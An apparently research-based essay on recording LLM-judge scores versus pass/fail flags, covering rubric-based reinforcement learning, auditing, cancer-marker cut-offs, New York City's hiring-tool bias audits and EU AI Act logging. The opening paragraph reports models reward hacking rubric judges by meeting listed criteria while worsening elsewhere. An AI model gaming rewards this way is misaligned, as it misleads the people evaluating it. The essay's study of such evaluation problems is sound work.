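Binary rewards lose much of their protection against reward hacking when a judge must interpret the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on yes/no verdicts about lists of criteria. Judges that used the criteria preferred the trained model to the original, while judges without them had the opposite preference. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria about whether something is present, which a model can satisfy while getting worse in ways not covered by the list. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that, with the same judge and criteria, this reversal also depends on how the verdicts are combined.

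Developers can use programs to check the criteria that have a verifiable answer and use graded judgements for the rest. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, did this for questions about images. For a checkable criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the reply without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two. For other criteria, a judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1. Compared with checking only the final answer, this method raised average performance on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. The program checks also reduced the false positives that a model could exploit.

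### Two verdicts or three

*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) directly compares binary and three-valued rewards on medical questions. Suppose one answer omits a drug's dose and another gives the wrong dose. A binary judge gives both 0 for the dose criterion. The three-valued judge gives 0 for the omission and −1 for the false statement, so the model earns a higher reward for leaving the dose out than for inventing one.

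| Reward | HealthBench-Hard | Medical average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.30 | 45.98 | 70.59 |
| Yes/no criteria | 32.71 | 49.26 | 64.69 |
| Three-valued criteria | 36.40 | 51.51 | 62.96 |
| Three-valued criteria, with ties broken | 38.98 | 51.76 | 74.27 |

The third value improved the medical results but slightly lowered the general ones, which cover writing, science and following instructions. Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

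Averaging the criteria can still hide a dangerous error. An answer with two correct points and one false one scores (1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 3, or one third, the same as an answer with one correct point and two omissions. When all eight answers in a group had the same reward, the model could learn nothing from them, so the researchers had a judge compare the answers in pairs and used its preferences instead. With this method, the general average rose by 11 points (last row of the table), mostly because the model became much better at following instructions.

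## What an auditor can reconstruct from recorded flags

An auditor who reviews an evaluation months later may have only its log. Suppose a travel company's log lists 10,000 chatbot answers, each with a date and a relevance flag. The threshold was 0.7, 84% of the answers passed, and the software discarded the scores.

The auditor can count failures by week, see whether the pass rate has changed, and correct that rate for the judge's errors if the error rates are known. But the auditor can't use the log to calculate the pass rate at a different threshold. If the threshold were raised to 0.8, every answer that failed would still fail, but any number of the answers that passed could fail too, so the new pass rate could be anywhere from 0% to 84%.

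Near misses are also hard to find. If 400 of the answers scored within 0.02 of the threshold, a random sample of 100 will contain about four of them, whereas an auditor with the scores could find all 400. People affected by a decision also cannot learn how close it was. If an employer rejects everyone who scores below 70 and keeps only the verdicts, it cannot tell a rejected applicant whether they scored 69 or 31.

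### Changed system, changed judge or changed threshold

Suppose the company's pass rate falls from 89% to 73% in a month. If the scores were normally distributed around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.08, any of these events would produce that fall:

- the company raised the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75;
- the chatbot got worse, and every answer now scores 0.05 lower;
- the company switched to a stricter judge, which scores the same answers 0.05 lower.

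An auditor who has the scores and the threshold can tell the first event from the other two. A record of the judge's version helps tell those two apart, but if the chatbot and the judge changed in the same month, the auditor has to run the old judge on the new answers. That requires the answers and access to the old judge.

Changes can also cancel out. If the chatbot's scores fall by 0.05 and somebody lowers the threshold by 0.05, the pass rate stays at 89% and the log shows nothing unusual.

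### A decline that the pass rate misses

A pass rate can also stay steady while a system gets much worse. The table shows a chatbot whose median score falls by 0.05 a month, with a pass threshold of 0.7. Scores are normally distributed around the median and capped at 1.

| Month | Median score | Pass rate, standard deviation 0.02 | Pass rate, standard deviation 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.95 | 100% | 99.9% |
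| February | 0.90 | 100% | 99.4% |
| March | 0.85 | 100% | 97.0% |
| April | 0.80 | 100% | 89.4% |
| May | 0.75 | 99.4% | 73.4% |
| June | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |

If the answers are all of similar quality, the pass rate hardly moves while the median falls from 0.95 to 0.75. A month later, half the answers fail. An engineer who saw only the flags would look for something that broke in June, although the decline began in February. With the scores, samples of 100 answers each from January and February would have been enough to detect the decline.

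The pass rate shows a decline in quality earlier when scores vary more, because the weakest answers reach the threshold first. It is therefore least useful as a warning for very consistent systems, which are also the ones their owners are most likely to trust.

### The minimum record

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by recording six things besides the flag.

| Field | What it makes possible | Main cost or risk |
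|---|---|---|
| Score | Trying other thresholds, finding near misses, spotting drift | Readers may take tiny differences seriously |
| Threshold | Telling a changed threshold from changed scores | Almost none |
| Judge and prompt version | Telling a changed judge from a changed system | A provider may update a model without renaming it |
| Rubric (the scoring instructions) | Checking what raters had to judge | Somebody must keep the old versions |
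| Individual ratings | Measuring disagreement, combining votes in another way | May identify raters |
| Reason | Grouping failures by cause, explaining a decision | May repeat personal data from the output |

Storage is seldom a good reason to leave these details out of the log. For a million answers, four-byte scores take 4 megabytes, and five separate ratings per answer take 20 megabytes. A 100-word reason for each answer brings about 600 megabytes more, which fits on a phone. The threshold, versions and rubric rarely change, so the log can store each of them once and refer to it by a short code.

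Privacy is a better reason to limit what is kept. A judge's explanation for failing a medical answer might mention the patient's diagnosis, and individual ratings on a political topic could reveal what a named rater thinks. An evaluator can replace raters' names with codes, restrict access to the explanations, and delete them sooner than the scores. Access limits and early deletion can also apply to the original answers, which an auditor needs for rescoring but which may contain more personal data than anything else in the log.

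Scores can also look more precise than they are, because a judge can score the same output differently from one run to the next. The evaluator can record how much scores vary on a sample and round the scores that people see. A judge's stated reasons also need caution, since the LLM judges that graded mathematical proofs often identified a serious flaw and then passed the proof anyway.

### How cancer researchers report cut-offs

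Cancer researchers have faced this problem for decades, because they often measure a tumour marker, such as the amount of a protein in a tumour, and divide patients into "positive" and "negative". *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* (Altman, McShane and colleagues, 2012) cites a review of one marker, p53, in bladder cancer. The cut-offs for a positive result ranged from 1% to 75%, so the same tumour could be positive in one study and negative in another.

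REMARK is a checklist of 20 items for such studies, and three of them correspond closely to the record above:

- Item 5 asks for the laboratory method in detail, including the chemicals or kits, the quality checks, the scoring protocol and any tests of reproducibility. For an LLM judge, the equivalents are the model and prompt version, the rubric and the results of repeated runs.
- Item 11 asks how the researchers handled the marker's values and how they chose any cut-off. It is especially important to declare one that they chose after trying many.
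- Item 13 asks for the distribution of the marker and the number of missing values.

Altman and colleagues say that reporting a continuous marker only in categories is not enough, though researchers may add categories to the full data. One of their examples of good reporting is a chart of marker scores in 372 breast tumours. It marks the median, which separates "low" from "high", so a reader can see how many tumours lie close to the cutoff.

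Another of their examples shows why readers need both versions. In a breast cancer study, a marker was a statistically significant predictor of relapse when the researchers divided patients into high and low groups (*P* = 0.01), but not when they analysed the marker as a continuous variable (*P* = 0.13). Someone who saw only the first result would be too confident in the marker.

According to the guidance, doctors need categories, and therefore cut-offs, to make decisions, but statistical analysis does not need them.

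Getting people to follow such advice is harder. *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer* (Mallett, Royston and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 47 studies from 2005, the year in which REMARK first appeared. Only one kept all its continuous variables continuous, 24 converted all of them into categories, and 13 did not make clear what they had done. Following such advice is easier for an evaluation team because software can fill in most of the fields.

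### New York City's bias audits

New York City's rules on hiring software include the conversion of scores into flags. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The law took effect in July 2023.

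The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defined the calculations. Its first proposal, DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), compared the average scores of different groups. The final version, DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), instead counts how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample:

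scoring rate = people in the group above the median ÷ people in the group

impact ratio = group's scoring rate ÷ highest scoring rate of any group.

In the city's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". The tool scores 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women above the median, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82.

The change solved a problem with the ratio of averages, which depends on where the scale starts. If two groups average 60 and 75, the ratio is 0.80, but adding 100 points to everyone's score raises it to 0.91. The new ratio stays the same because the same people remain above the median. But the auditor now treats a candidate just above the median the same as the best candidate in the sample.

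#### The four-fifths rule

Readers of these audits often apply a second cutoff, the four-fifths rule, under which US federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which DCWP cites as a basis for its calculations. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and a ratio below 0.8 does not prove illegal discrimination.

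In small groups, one person can decide the result. In the city's example of a tool that selects candidates, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. With one more, the ratio would be 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out groups like this one that make up less than 2% of the data, but the auditor must still publish those groups' numbers.

The federal basis for the rule is now in doubt. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed ending the EEO-1 report, from which Local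 Law 144 takes its categories of race and sex. None of this repeals the city's law, but the city may have to define those categories itself.

#### A gap above the median

The median can hide a large difference among top candidates. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) gives examples in which two groups have the same median but different spreads. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with a median of 50, and the standard deviation is 8 in Group A and 12 in Group B.

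| Employer's cut-off | Group A above it | Group B above it | Impact ratio of the lower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 89.4% | 79.8% | 0.89 (B) |
| 50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 10.6% | 20.2% | 0.52 (A) |
| 70 | 0.6% | 4.8% | 0.13 (A) |

The audit would report a perfect ratio of 1.00. But an employer that interviews everyone above 60 would interview nearly twice as many people from Group B, and one with a cut-off of 70 would interview almost eight times as many. An outsider could not discover this from the published summary, which gives only the number of applicants, the scoring rates and the ratios.

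Filippi and colleagues also examined ten models that a recruitment company had trained to score candidates from 0 to 100, using data on 77,460 people. The company's actual cut-off was 50, which usually differed from the median. The study made 20 comparisons between a cut-off of 50 and a cut-off at the median, covering sex and ethnicity for each model. In four of these, at least one group fell below 0.8 at one cut-off but not at the other.

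| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the actual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black candidates | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| 2 | Asian candidates | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| 3 | Candidates of two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| 5 | Candidates of two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |

Using the median hid a substantial gap for models 3 and 5. For model 1, the two ratios are almost the same but fall on either side of 0.8. For model 2, using the median indicated a problem that did not occur at the company's own cut-off.

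Filippi and colleagues, who work for a company that sells these audits, propose averaging the ratio over every possible cut-off. But that average was 0.83 for model 3 and 0.84 for model 5, so an auditor relying on it would have missed both gaps. Filippi and colleagues accept that an auditor who knows the employer's cut-off should use it. Otherwise, the auditor could publish the ratio at several cut-offs, as in the first table.

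#### What the published audits show

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every audit the researchers could find from the law's first 16 months, 116 in total. It describes the median as an unrealistic cut-off, because employers set their own. It also reports that 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Most ratios could still be above 0.8, because a single audit reports many ratios and needs only one low one to count towards the 53%. In a smaller collection, from *Null Compliance* (2024), 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8.

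Missing data made even these figures uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. The rules do not let auditors fill in the gaps by inference, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated how far each ratio could move if all the missing applicants belonged to one group. If *x* applicants are missing, that group's selection rate lies between

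selected ÷ (applicants + *x*) and (selected + *x*) ÷ (applicants + *x*).

In the city's own selection example, 170 of 390 Black applicants advance, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84, but another 250 applicants are of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 27% (if none of the 250 advanced) or as high as 66% (if all of them did), so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. Across the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this kind of extreme assumption. Assuming instead that the missing applicants resembled the rest lowers that figure to 28%.

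Comparing one year with the next was also difficult. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a change in the ratios reflected a different tool or different applicants. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so the earlier figures survived only in saved copies. The researchers recommend version numbers, a public archive, and measures of disparity across the whole range of scores.

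Some audits had little connection to real hiring. One used randomly generated scores instead of a tool's actual output. A complete record of those scores would not have helped, so an auditor also needs to know where the data came from.

### Logging under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include tools for screening job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

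The article does not list scores or thresholds among the things hiring tools must record. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, it requires logs to include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. The drift example shows that a log of flags can be a poor basis for the monitoring the article is meant to support, though a hiring company could argue that such a log is enough.

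Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy and the relevant accuracy measures in the instructions for use. It does not prescribe a measure, so a provider might report accuracy at one threshold without showing how performance changes at others. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer could explain a decision much better with the score and the reason than with the flag alone.

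These duties were due to apply to hiring tools from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

### Why regulators may still prefer flags

A rule based on flags is easier to explain and check. An applicant can understand "40% of women and 50% of men advanced" without knowing about distributions, and can check the ratio of 0.8 with one division. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that a company can calculate impact ratios in everyday use without knowing which candidates would have been good employees. It also warns that the ratio alone can mislead, because equal selection rates do not show that a tool judges individuals fairly.

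Simple rules also leave less room for argument. If each auditor could choose the cut-off or the measure, a company could look for the combination that made its tool look best. In a public comment on New York City's draft rules, one writer argued that clear rules would help companies comply, but also asked for rules that went beyond impact ratios. Because the rules require every audit to report the same kinds of ratios, Gerchick and colleagues could compare 116 audits after converting the reports from various formats into a single dataset.

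But a simple measure has not made Local Law 144 easy to enforce. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York state comptroller, who called the enforcement ineffective. DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached DCWP, a problem that more detailed scores would not have fixed.

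A regulator can keep the advantages of a flag without losing the scores by requiring every company to publish the same ratio at the cut-off it uses and to keep the underlying scores for inspectors. The public could then compare companies easily, and an inspector who suspected a gap among the top candidates could check the scores for it.
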